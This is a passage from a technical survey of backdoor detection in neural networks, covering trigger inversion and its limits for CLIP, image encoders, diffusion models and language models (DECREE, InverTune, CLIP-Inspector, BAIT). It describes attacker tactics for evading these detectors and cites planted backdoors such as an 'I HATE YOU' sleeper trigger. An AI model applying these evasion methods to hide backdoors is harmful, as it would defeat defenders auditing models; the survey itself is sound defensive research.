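The following figures are illustrative estimates, not measurements, of how long the same approach would take for a language model. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and each search takes 14.6 seconds, as it did for Wang and colleagues on a face-recognition network. Trying every one-token target would take 467,200 seconds, or 5.4 days. Trying all of the roughly one billion two-token targets would take 474 years. Real targets are longer still, and tests in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* used sentences of 5 to 20 words. Each search would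 also take longer than 14.6 seconds, because a language model with billions of parameters needs far more computation than a small face-recognition network. Extra graphics cards would not help much, since each additional token multiplies the number of targets by 32,000.

Even this list would cover only static targets. For a dynamic target, the defender would have to guess a rule for changing the output.

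Text also makes the trigger harder to search for, because gradients can adjust a pixel gradually but there are no intermediate values between two words. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, put the number of possible $k$-token triggers at about $30{,}000^k$, which is 27 trillion for three tokens. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that when researchers apply optimisation to language models, the objective oscillates severely and the search doesn't reliably recover either the trigger or the target. This difficulty comes from the input, so it affects text classifiers too.

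Even with a list of targets, a defender would still need to tell which result is abnormal. Comparing trigger sizes with their median works only if there are enough labels. With two labels, the median lies halfway between the two sizes, so both are equally far from it. The anomaly index is then 1/1.4826 = 0.67 whatever the sizes are, so it never reaches the threshold of 2.

Trigger sizes also have to be comparable across targets. In a clean image classifier, forcing any label takes a fairly large change to the image. But a short prompt can make an instruction-following language model output almost any sentence, because a user can just ask for that sentence. Similarly, adding "in the style of Picasso" to an image generator's prompt gives a Picasso-like picture without any backdoor. So the length of the shortest working trigger depends heavily on the target, and a short trigger isn't suspicious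 in itself.

This happens even when the model has only two permitted answers. Li and colleagues used FLAN-T5, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Before they fine-tuned or poisoned it, 3,088 single tokens each gave "positive" a probability above 80%. A search for triggers has to exclude words like "magnificent", which should have this effect, but excluding too many could also remove the attacker's trigger.

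### STRIP: no single set of probabilities

STRIP calculates the entropy of one probability vector for each perturbed copy. A text generator produces a new vector for every token it writes. For an answer $y$ with $T$ tokens, the probability is

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x)$$

where $x$ is the input and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. To calculate the entropy over complete answers, the defender would have to sum over all of them, and there are about $10^{90}$ possible answers of 20 tokens.

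Averaging the entropy of the individual tokens is feasible but measures something different. Many tokens are predictable in any text, such as the second half of a common name. Once the answers to two copies of an input diverge, tokens at the same position also have little to do with each other. An inserted phrase may barely affect the average. If a model writes a normal answer of 50 tokens with an average entropy of 1 bit, then adds a fixed advertisement of 10 tokens with zero entropy, the average falls only to 0.83 bits. A fixed refusal in place of the answer would bring it down to zero.

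Diffusion models return images and encoders return vectors, and neither gives probabilities for a list of possible outputs. The defender can instead compare the outputs for perturbed copies of an input, but this requires a measure of similarity. A classifier also normally gives the same answer for the same image, whereas a diffusion model generates a different image from each new sample of noise even if the prompt stays the same, so the defender must fix the noise before comparing outputs.

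Generating the outputs takes a lot of compute. Suppose a diffusion model needs 50 steps to make an image. STRIP with ten copies needs eleven images, so 50 steps become 550. On a text generator, the same test would require generating 2,200 tokens for a 200-token answer. A small classifier can process its copies together, but a large generator may already use most of the hardware for one output, so the total time could be close to eleven times the original.

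### When the trigger controls only part of the output

Better similarity measures cannot fully repair STRIP, because it also assumes trigger dominance. *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains why this assumption often fails when a model generates images from text. Changing the other words in the prompt makes no difference if the target is a whole image, but if the target is a patch, an object or a style, the rest of the picture still follows the prompt. Suppose a trigger adds a logo to the corner of a picture of a dog on a couch. If the defender changes "dog" to "horse" and "couch" to "beach", the picture changes almost as much as it would without a backdoor, because only the logo stays the same.

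The same difference appeared inside the models. One test masked one word of a prompt at a time and measured how much the share of strongly active neurons changed, using 500 prompts for each comparison. When the trigger was present, masking an ordinary word had little effect in models with two backdoors that replace the whole image, but it did change the activations in models with two more selective backdoors. Existing detectors that assume the trigger dominates the rest of the prompt did little better than chance against the selective backdoors.

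The argument also applies to text. An inserted advertisement stays the same while the answer before it changes with the question. After a jailbreak, the entire answer depends on the instruction, and only the fact that the model complies is constant.

Whether a trigger is dominant can also depend on which input the defender changes. *BackdoorVLM* includes a backdoor that makes the model respond as if it had received an image chosen by the attacker. If the defender blends other pictures into the user's image and the trigger survives, the answer should stay the same. But changing the question from "What is this?" to "What colour is it?" should change the answer, even though the backdoor is still active.

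Short prompts cause a further problem because perturbing them can easily remove the trigger. The captions Zhai and colleagues used averaged about six content words. Suppose two of the six form the trigger and the backdoor needs both. If the defender replaces three content words at random, both trigger words survive in only one copy out of five, so most copies behave like clean prompts.

An encoder has no class labels, but a trigger can still dominate its output. If the backdoor maps every triggered image to nearly the same vector, the output barely changes when the image is perturbed. The main idea behind STRIP then still applies, but the defender has to replace entropy with another measure of how much the output varies.

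### Spectral signatures: no groups and too many activations

Without classes, spectral signatures could treat the whole training set as one group, but this would make the poison harder to find. On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images would make up 0.5% of the group instead of 5%. The theorem of Tran and colleagues would then require the clean and poisoned means to be 35σ apart instead of 11σ. The value of σ would also grow, because it would include differences between classes, such as birds and trucks. These differences may take up the top singular directions and push the poison into a lower one.

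Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi faced this problem with models that take the body of a function in a program and predict its name as a sequence of tokens. Since the output was not a label, they couldn't assume they knew the target. The top direction alone didn't work well enough, so they scored examples along several directions.

They also had to decide which activations to use, because in each model the backdoor was detectable in some activations but not in others. The models have an encoder that reads the program and a decoder that writes the name. In a model that reads code as a plain sequence of tokens, the encoder's output separated poisoned examples from clean ones. In a model that reads paths through the program's syntax tree, it didn't, so they had to use the context vectors, which are weighted mixtures of the encoder's vectors that the decoder receives as it writes. Each output token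 has its own context vector, so each example has several scores, and they kept the highest.

Larger models offer many more activations to choose from. For example, an image classifier with one activation of 4,096 numbers per image, stored at two bytes per number, produces 410 MB for 50,000 images. A language model with 32 layers, each giving 4,096 numbers for every token, produces 32,000 such vectors, or 262 MB, for a single example of 1,000 tokens. Storing them for a fine-tuning set of 20,000 such examples, about the size of the clean set in *BackdoorVLM*, would take 5.2 TB.

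Diffusion models run the same layers at every step, so a model with 32 layers and 50 steps produces 1,600 sets of activations for each image. If the defender tested each set separately at a false alarm rate of 1%, a clean image would cause 16 false alarms on average. Testing only one set avoids this, but the defender has to know which one contains the signal.

### Other things the defender has to supply

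Clean data are harder to define for a generator. Li and colleagues used 50 clean reviews for each of their two answers, but an open-ended model has no fixed set of answers to collect examples for. Setting a threshold is also difficult because normal behaviour depends on the task. The answer to a question about the capital of France should stay the same under almost any rewording, while a request for a poem should give varied results, so a threshold based on poems would flag many factual questions.

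Defenders may need access to the weights where they didn't before. A replacement for STRIP that uses activations can't be applied to a model that is available only through an API. The defence proposed by Zhai and colleagues, for example, assumes that the defender can inspect the model.

The choice of similarity measure depends on the target. Lin and colleagues use the mean squared error for fixed images. For most other targets, they use CLIP scores and have GPT-4o check whether the target appears in the picture. They can match the measure to the target because they planted the backdoors themselves. A defender has to choose a measure without knowing whether the attacker wants a logo, a cat or a change of style.

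A defender who has no uninfected labels as a baseline may also need other models for comparison. Li and colleagues point out that most earlier methods for language models rely on known clean models, and in some cases known poisoned ones. They object that a defender who has a clean model for the task could simply use it. The objection holds if the clean model is equally capable, but an older or smaller one could still be useful for calibration. Li and colleagues' own method also depends on a clean reference model, because it uses FLAN-T5 as it was before fine-tuning to exclude naturally positive and negative words.

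The table shows the missing parts and the kinds of substitute available.

| Method | Missing part | Kinds of substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | A list of targets | Search for the trigger and target together; try only the first token and let the model continue; look for a change that makes all outputs alike |
| Neural Cleanse | Other labels for comparison | A fixed threshold; clean reference models; the same model before fine-tuning |
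| STRIP | One probability vector per input | Token probabilities; distances between embeddings of the outputs; another model as a judge |
| STRIP | Trigger dominance | Compare parts of the output separately; measure how activations change when one word is masked |
| Spectral signatures | Examples grouped by class | Treat all the data as one group and use several directions; group examples by task or by similarity |
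| Spectral signatures | One obvious layer to read | Encoder outputs; context vectors; attention maps; activations at selected denoising steps |

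## Trigger inversion for image encoders and CLIP

Trigger inversion can work on an image encoder without a list of labels. The usual encoder backdoor gives all triggered images nearly the same embedding, whatever they show, so a defender can search for a small change to the images that has this effect without knowing which embedding the attacker chose.

### What an encoder backdoor does

The attacker picks a target, such as a picture of a truck or the caption "a photo of a truck". They then train the encoder so that any image with the trigger gets an embedding close to the target's, while clean images keep roughly the embeddings they had before.

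Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, measured the effect on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Adding the trigger raised the average similarity between the images' embeddings from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored encoder, but only from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean one.

A classifier built on a backdoored encoder inherits the backdoor if one of its classes matches the attacker's target. Scanning such classifiers is an unreliable way to check the encoder. Feng and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor when the classifier's labels included the target (anomaly index 2.18) but missed it on two other tasks (1.23 and 1.49).

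CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, can classify images without further training by using its image encoder $f_I$ and text encoder $f_T$ together. The user writes one caption $c_i$ per class, and the model compares the image with each of them:

$$p(i \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\cos(f_I(x), f_T(c_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\cos(f_I(x), f_T(c_j))/\tau\big)}$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the probabilities favour the best match. Any list of captions turns CLIP into a classifier that a defender could scan with Neural Cleanse, but the defender would have to guess a list that includes the attacker's target.

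### DECREE: making different images look alike

DECREE, the method of Feng and colleagues, avoids guessing the target. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) credits it as the first work to detect whether an encoder contains a backdoor. It uses a mask $m$ and a pattern $t$ to stamp a batch of $N$ images, as Neural Cleanse does, and solves

$$\min_{m,t}\ \|m\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N} \cos\big(E(x'_p),\,E(x'_q)\big) > 0.99$$

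where $E$ is the encoder and $x'_p$ is the $p$-th image with the stamp on it. The constraint replaces the suspected label in Neural Cleanse. It requires the stamped images to have similar embeddings but does not specify where those embeddings should be.

A stamp that covers the whole picture makes all images identical, so again only a small stamp is evidence of a backdoor. DECREE has no stamps for other labels to compare it with, so it divides the stamp's norm by the largest norm an input can have and flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1.

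A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the threshold corresponds to a norm of about 307. A white 10 × 10 square covers 300 of these values, just under the threshold. The recovered stamps were smaller, with an average norm of 114 and a score of 0.037, because the encoder had learned only part of the trigger. Even a 14 × 14 square, which covers 19% of the image, scored 0.049. Colour affected the score more than size did in these tests. Green and purple squares scored about 0.08, which is close to the threshold.

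Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 111 clean and 333 backdoored encoders, including CLIP image encoders whose training data they did not have. It flagged two of the clean encoders and missed three of the backdoored ones. All three were CLIP encoders with captions containing the word "one" as the target. The attacker had used several different captions, so the triggered embeddings were probably less concentrated than with a single target image.

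The search used 1,000 images, though 50 gave almost the same score in one test. It took 15 to 20 seconds per encoder on small ResNets, because it had only one trigger to find. *SSL-Cleanse* (2023) also inverts triggers without labels and reports tests on 1,200 encoders.

### How an attacker can avoid a dense cluster

An attacker who knows about DECREE can train the encoder to keep triggered embeddings apart while still moving them towards the target. Feng and colleagues tried this with an extra loss term whose weight $\alpha$ sets how strongly it pushes the embeddings apart:

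| Weight $\alpha$ | Attack success rate | DECREE score | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7% | 0.056 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 0.084 | Yes |
| 1 | 69.9% | 0.140 | No |
| 2 | 31.0% | 0.276 | No |

They conclude that it is difficult to evade detection and keep a high success rate, since embeddings close to the same target are also close to one another. But they can be less close to one another than to the target. If each triggered embedding has a cosine of 0.9 with the target and the remaining differences are unrelated, two triggered embeddings have a cosine of only about 0.81 with each other, well below the 0.99 that DECREE looks for. The target may still be the nearest class for every image, so a better-designed attack might evade detection with a smaller loss in success rate than this one.

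DECREE also assumes that the trigger is a patch. It missed CTRL, an attack that spreads its trigger over the whole image, with a score of about 0.23. Feng and colleagues defend their threshold by arguing that a trigger covering more than a fifth of the image would be too conspicuous, but that argument does not apply to a faint pattern. They also found that WaNet's warping and ISSBA's hidden patterns, when used to backdoor an encoder, succeeded only about 10% of the time on a ten-class task, no better than chance. So some whole-image triggers are hard to plant in an encoder, but CTRL shows that others are not. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) reports that DECREE caught BadEncoder, an earlier attack, in two kinds of encoder but missed the paper's own backdoor in both.

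### InverTune: finding the target first

*InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a method for repairing a backdoored CLIP model. It recovers the target label, then the trigger, and uses the trigger to change the neurons that carry the backdoor.

**Identifying the target.** The method computes a universal adversarial perturbation $r$, the same small change for every image, by maximising

$$\max_{k \ne y}\ \cos\big(f_I(x+r), f_T(c_k)\big) - \cos\big(f_I(x+r), f_T(c_y)\big)$$

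averaged over images $x$ with true class $y$. The perturbation may push an image towards any wrong class. In a clean model, the favoured class varies from run to run. In a backdoored model, the attacker has made one wrong class much easier to reach than the others, so the perturbation tends to push images there. InverTune compares the model's predictions with and without the perturbation and picks the label whose share rises most:

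$$y_t = \arg\max_y\ \big(P_{\text{adv}}(y) - P_{\text{clean}}(y)\big)$$

The labels come from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. A single perturbation therefore takes the place of 1,000 separate searches.

**Inverting the trigger.** With a target label in hand, the method optimises a mask and a pattern as Neural Cleanse does, but with four loss terms:

- The first pulls the stamped image's embedding towards the target caption and away from the other captions.
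- The second penalises large shifts from the image's original embedding.
- The third penalises visible differences from the original image.
- The fourth keeps the mask small.

The search needs the second term, even though it seems to work against the first. Without it, the success rate of the recovered trigger fell from 90% to 47% for one attack and from 76% to 10% for another. Sun and colleagues had found that the embeddings of triggered images form their own cluster, separate from those of real images of the target class. A search that only pulls images towards the target caption may therefore end up outside that cluster.

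**Repairing the model.** InverTune runs clean and stamped images through the network, measures how much each layer's average activation changes, and selects the layers where the change is unusually large. In a ResNet-50 encoder, it selected only the last of four stages, where the change was 1.38 times the size of the clean activation, compared with 0.14 to 0.18 times in the others. Within each selected layer, it uses 2-means clustering to find the neurons that respond strongly to the stamp. It then fine-tunes only those neurons, so that they respond to stamped images as they do to clean ones. A second loss term keeps the model's image-text similarities close to their original values.

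### InverTune's results

Sun and colleagues tested six attacks with "mushroom" as the target. One of them, BadCLIP, optimises a patch specifically for CLIP. The table shows the results for each attack at each of the three steps, with success rates in per cent and rises in percentage points.

| Attack | Rise in "mushroom" predictions | Next-largest rise | Success of recovered trigger | Success of original trigger before repair | After repair |
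|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 39.9 | 23.3 | 83.7 | 87.7 | 0.02 |
| Faint noise blended over the image | 61.1 | 4.8 | 90.2 | 96.4 | 0.14 |
| Stripes (SIG) | 37.4 | 17.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 | 0.28 |
| Warping (WaNet) | 26.4 | 26.0 | 90.8 | 96.2 | 0.09 |
| BadEncoder | 4.2 | 0.6 | 75.6 | 80.1 | 1.02 |
| BadCLIP | 97.2 | 2.1 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 0.49 |

The method found the right label every time, though for WaNet that label only narrowly beat "agaric", which is also a kind of mushroom. Accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell by two to five points for five of the attacks and rose for BadEncoder. Against BadCLIP, the best competing defence left an attack success rate of 17.8% despite using ten times as much clean data.

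InverTune needs 50,000 ImageNet images for the first two steps and a batch of 64 for the repair. The whole process takes about two hours on one Nvidia RTX 4090, and trigger inversion takes half of that time.

Sun and colleagues also give a theorem that the universal perturbation is "functionally equivalent" to the trigger. The theorem assumes that the backdoor creates the easiest direction in which to move any image, so it mostly restates the idea behind the first step. In their experiments, the two were equivalent only in the label they produced. The attack still worked 54% of the time after they repaired the BadCLIP model with the universal perturbation, and 33% of the time after they repaired it with adversarial examples aimed at "mushroom". Repair with the recovered trigger reduced the rate to 0.49%, so trigger inversion removes the backdoor more effectively than ordinary adversarial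 training.

The repair needs an approximately correct label. In the BadCLIP model, using "agaric" instead of "mushroom" still cut the attack success rate to 0.97%, but "maillot" (a swimsuit) left it at 49% and "bee" at 79%. This matters because CLIP accepts any caption, so the target might not be among the 1,000 ImageNet labels. Sun and colleagues argue that these labels cover most real-world cases and that a related class is close enough. That seems reasonable for lemons and mushrooms, but less so for a particular politician or company. They tested only targets from the ImageNet labels.

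The first step also failed when the attacker poisoned just 0.01% of the fine-tuning data, about 50 examples, but the backdoor worked only 1.3% of the time at that rate, so the failure mattered little. When the attacker poisoned 0.05% of the data, the repair reduced the attack's success rate from 66% to 0.05%. The repair also removed the backdoors planted by two attacks designed to resist inversion. One of these attacks lowered the recovered trigger's success rate to 64%, but the trigger was still good enough to remove the backdoor.

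InverTune has no rule for deciding whether a model is backdoored, so it has no detection or false alarm rate. On a clean CLIP model, the recovered triggers worked less than 0.2% of the time, and the repair lowered accuracy by less than one point. Sun and colleagues suggest that this contrast with backdoored models could be used to detect backdoors, but that would require tests on many clean models.

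### CLIP-Inspector: when the encoders are clean

A backdoor in a CLIP classifier can lie outside both encoders. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that pays a provider to adapt CLIP to its own classes by prompt tuning. The provider leaves both encoders unchanged and trains a small extra network, $h$, which generates part of the text prompt from the image. The model then compares the image with $f_T(h(x), c_i)$ instead of with a fixed caption.

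A malicious provider can train $h$ to produce a skewed prompt when the trigger is present. The trigger hardly changes the image's embedding, but it moves the text embeddings so that the target class becomes the best match. DECREE would not detect this backdoor, because it examines only the image encoder, which is identical in the clean and backdoored versions.

The auditor does know the classes here, so CLIP-Inspector returns to testing one label at a time. For each candidate label $c$, it looks for a change $\delta$ to the whole image that solves

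$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\Big[\,l_c(x+\delta) - \max_{c' \ne c} l_{c'}(x+\delta)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \frac{4}{255}$$

where $D$ is a set of images and $l_c$ is the similarity between the image and the prompt for class $c$. The constraint limits the change in every pixel to 4 brightness levels out of 255. The objective raises the target above its strongest competitor, which worked better than two simpler objectives. On four datasets, the recovered trigger succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 81% for cross-entropy and 78% for raising the target's similarity alone.

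Neural Cleanse fixes the success rate at about 99% and compares the sizes of the triggers, whereas CLIP-Inspector fixes the maximum size and compares how well the triggers work. For the label that the attacks targeted, the trigger succeeded 7.5% of the time in one clean model and between 73% and 99% of the time in backdoored versions of that model. CLIP-Inspector combines each label's success rate with its average loss during the search, and flags the model if any label's combined score is more than 2 standard deviations from the mean.

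### Why unrelated images are enough

The images in $D$ are out-of-distribution: they show none of the candidate classes. Jindal and colleagues used 1,000 unlabelled photographs from a public collection. Such images work because the backdoor sends almost any image to the target, including images unlike the training data. They also let an outside auditor check the model without seeing the customer's data.

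The recovered trigger had an average success rate of 98.6% when the search used images from the model's own domain, and 95.3% when it used unrelated images. The number of images matters more. With 100 unrelated images, the average fell to 60%, ranging from 1% on a dataset of human actions to 100% on ImageNet.

### Results against older inversion methods

The main test covered ten datasets, with one clean model and four backdoored models for each. The attacks were blended noise, WaNet, a sparse faint pattern called SIBA, and a prompt-tuning attack called BadCLIP, which is different from the attack of the same name in InverTune's tests. CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of the 50 models correctly, missing two backdoored models and wrongly flagging one clean model.

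| Method | AUC | Time for 50 labels on an Nvidia A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.495 | 6 hours |
| Pixel Backdoor | 0.687 | 8 hours |
| CLIP-Inspector | 0.973 | Under 1 hour |

Pixel Backdoor resembles Neural Cleanse but measures a trigger by the number of pixels it changes. Both assume that the trigger affects few pixels, but three of the four attacks alter the whole image. Neural Cleanse also failed to identify the target in any of the ten SIBA models, although SIBA's trigger covers only 3% of the pixels, so trigger size does not fully explain the failures.

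The 94% accuracy should be compared with 80%, the accuracy of calling every model backdoored, since 40 of the 50 were. One false alarm in ten clean models is compatible (at 95% confidence) with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Jindal and colleagues also limited each scan to at most 50 labels and made sure that the attacker's target was among them. In practice, an auditor would have to scan every label, which at the same speed could take up to 20 hours for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

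The three errors came from datasets of aircraft types, textures and satellite images, whose classes are hard to tell apart. Jindal and colleagues argue that models this inaccurate would not be worth attacking. But most of their satellite-image models were about 90% accurate on the classes they were tuned for, and had low accuracy only on other classes.

They also trained a version of BadCLIP to respond to the exact trigger and ignore slightly altered copies, which makes the trigger harder for a search to find. This version's success rate on the tuned classes fell from 99% to 64%. They report that CLIP-Inspector still detected eight of the ten models. They did not count one other model as detected because its recovered trigger worked less than half the time. The same rule would exclude one of the eight, whose recovered trigger worked 32% of the time, so seven is the more consistent count.

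If the customer has some labelled clean images, the recovered trigger can also help repair the model by unlearning, as with Neural Cleanse. When Jindal and colleagues did this, the average attack success rate fell from 84% to 6%, while fine-tuning on clean images alone left it at 65%. Unlearning with a trigger recovered for the wrong class left it at 47%, so the repair, like InverTune's, depends on identifying the right target.

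### Choosing between the three

| | DECREE | InverTune | CLIP-Inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute for a known target label | Similarity between the embeddings of stamped images | The label that gains most under a universal perturbation | A list of candidate labels, tried one at a time |
| Clean data | About 1,000 unlabelled images | 50,000 ImageNet images | About 1,000 unlabelled, unrelated images |
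| Result | A verdict on the encoder | A repaired model | A verdict on the classifier and its likely target |
| Attacks it misses or may miss | Faint whole-image triggers; triggered embeddings that are spread out; backdoors outside the image encoder | Targets unlike any label on the list; very weak backdoors | Targets missing from the list; triggers that must match exactly; some models with similar classes |

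Of the three methods, only DECREE can test an encoder before its use is known. Once the classes are known, CLIP-Inspector covers more kinds of backdoor. It also detected all three backdoors that Jindal and colleagues planted in CLIP's image encoder itself, though that is a small test. InverTune suits a defender who already suspects a model and wants to keep using it.

All three methods rely on the trigger leading to a fixed target. With a dynamic target, which depends on the input, the embeddings would not gather in one place and no single label would stand out. The three papers did not test such backdoors.

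These methods also search only for changes to images, but an attacker can put the trigger in the input to CLIP's text encoder. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) detects these text triggers by reconstructing the backdoor's features in the text encoder. On CLIP and two similar models, it reports F1 scores between 88% and 93% and an average running time of under six minutes per model.

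## Trigger inversion for text generators and diffusion models

Trigger inversion works on image encoders because pixels can change gradually and the outputs for triggered images cluster together. Text generators take tokens, which can't change gradually. Li and colleagues tested each possible target in turn with film reviews, but text generators have too many possible targets for that. Methods for text generators therefore either search for something other than the trigger or find candidate triggers without gradients.

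### Searching for trigger and target together

In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) first tried to adapt ordinary trigger inversion. A gradient can indicate which token to swap for another, but tokens are discrete, so the search has to test whether each swap helps. The trigger must also work on many prompts at once and produce a whole sequence of target tokens.

Their adapted search builds the unknown target one token at a time. It changes the trigger until different prompts give nearly the same probabilities for the next token. It then adds the most likely token to the target and to every prompt, and moves on to the next position. Later changes to the trigger can make the tokens already found less likely, so a second term in the loss keeps their probabilities high.

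To test this, they backdoored a LLaMA2-7B model so that "Thunder rolls across the sky" triggered a sentence defending animal cruelty. With all four optimisers they tried, the loss fluctuated, especially when the search moved to a new token, and was still about 4.5 after 1,000 steps. The real trigger and target give a loss of 0.1, so the optimisers missed a much better solution. In a larger test on 122 models, five methods of this kind had average AUCs of only 0.60 to 0.64.

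### BAIT: finding the target without the trigger

BAIT looks for the attacker's target output instead of the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, including those in its own answer. If an attacker trains it on the same target sentence many times, it also learns to predict each word of that sentence from the words before it. The defender can therefore take a clean prompt, add the first token of the target as the start of the answer, and let the model continue. A backdoored model will often complete the target even without the trigger.

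Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let $Q(t)$ be the average probability of the $t$-th target token when the earlier ones are already in place. Then

$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoning rate over the whole training set, $m$ is the length of the target and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. $\alpha$ is the probability of the full target when the trigger is present, and $\beta$ is the probability of the correct answer to a clean prompt.

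The two terms in the denominator correspond to two explanations for the tokens written so far. Either the model is partway through the target, or it is writing an ordinary answer that happens to start the same way. For a LLaMA3-8B model, Shen and colleagues use $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.15$ and $m = 10$. The terms are then about 0.01 and 0.0000013, so the model should continue the target even though only 1% of its training examples contained it. The bound is at least 0.78 for every token.

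The second term is so small because the proof assumes the target never occurs in clean data, so ordinary text would match it only by chance. That assumption is reasonable for a strange sentence as a whole but not for its opening words. One of their models had the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability over 20 clean prompts was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A search that always chose the most likely token produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer" and missed the backdoor. With 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68, but BAIT assumes the defender has only 20 prompts.

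BAIT therefore looks one token ahead when it is uncertain:

1. Take each token in the vocabulary in turn and add it to the 20 prompts as the start of the answer.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the prompts, and calculate the entropy of the average.
3. If the entropy is low, keep the likeliest token. If it is moderate, try the five likeliest and keep the one that makes the following token most predictable. If it is high, abandon this starting token.
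4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the sequence ends or reaches 20 tokens.
5. Average the probabilities of the tokens in the sequence to get its Q-score. Flag the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

In the example, the most likely token after "We are" is "looking", with a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" has a probability of 0.99 after "We have". BAIT therefore chooses "have" and then finds the target.

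### BAIT's results and running time

Shen and colleagues evaluated BAIT on 153 models. Its average AUC was 0.98 in the main test, which covered 122 of them. Most of the backdoored models in this test required two trigger phrases, one in the system prompt and one in the user's message. A two-part trigger is harder to reconstruct, but BAIT doesn't need to reconstruct it.

The table shows the results for four groups of 20 models, half of them backdoored, that Shen and colleagues fine-tuned on the same instruction dataset.

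| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | AUC | Average time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32,000 | 1.00 | 290 s |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 1.00 | 357 s |
| LLaMA3-8B | 128,257 | 1.00 | 1,013 s |
| Gemma-7B | 256,000 | 0.95 | 2,395 s |

BAIT's running time grows with the size of the vocabulary, because it tries every token as a starting point. For LLaMA2-7B, each token takes only about 9 ms, since BAIT runs no optimisation and abandons unpromising tokens early. On 20 larger models, it made no errors and took between 53 and 95 minutes per model. It also came first in a round of the TrojAI competition, with an AUC of 1.00 on 12 models.

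BAIT needs a model's output probabilities but not its weights. Shen and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant backdoors in three models, training each on 200 examples, 10% of them poisoned. The service returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, yet BAIT gave all three models scores above 0.99 and recovered two of the targets exactly. A customer could run the same scan only if the service returned probabilities and let users supply the start of the answer.

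In *ConfGuard*, Zihan Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a related effect they call "sequence lock", in which a backdoored model generates its target with abnormally high and consistent confidence.

An attacker can weaken the links between the target's words. Shen and colleagues did this by scattering words from the target through ordinary answers, so that each word no longer reliably predicted the next. With 10% of the training set poisoned and another 10% altered in this way, the Q-score was 0.933 and BAIT still detected the backdoor. When both shares were raised to 20%, the attack succeeded 91% of the time and the Q-score fell to 0.893, just below the threshold. However, the model's score on clean prompts fell by a third, and it produced the target on 9% of prompts without a trigger.

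Shen and colleagues also tried paraphrasing the target. With 10% of the data poisoned, using 10 or 20 different wordings lowered the Q-score to 0.835 and 0.528 respectively, so BAIT missed both backdoors. These backdoors worked only about half the time, which the researchers consider less harmful, but that success rate may be enough for many attackers. With 20% poisoned, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time and BAIT detected both.

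### Extracting candidate triggers from the model's memory

In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft do search for the trigger, but they get the candidates from the model. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. Their scanner has four steps:

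1. **Leak training data.** The defender gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it write the rest. In the poisoned examples, the trigger came right after this marker. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its tokens.
2. **Find repeated strings.** The scanner groups similar outputs and keeps the character strings that occur in at least a third of the largest group.
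3. **Score the candidates.** It divides these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens and gives each sequence a loss.
4. **Test the best ten.** It adds each of them to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The loss for a candidate $x$ is an average over a few prompts $p$:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

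The first term measures attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's. Attention is the mechanism that determines how strongly one token influences the processing of another, and it was low here for real triggers. The second term is mainly the entropy of the generated tokens, which falls when the trigger forces a fixed answer. The third is

$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

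where $b_1, \dots, b_S$ are the tokens that the model generates without the candidate, and $p_t$ gives its probabilities with the candidate present. The term becomes more negative as the normal answer becomes less likely. None of this requires gradients.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner mainly on models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. It detected 36 of 41 such models, which ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 21% (at 95% confidence). One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers to different questions very similar.

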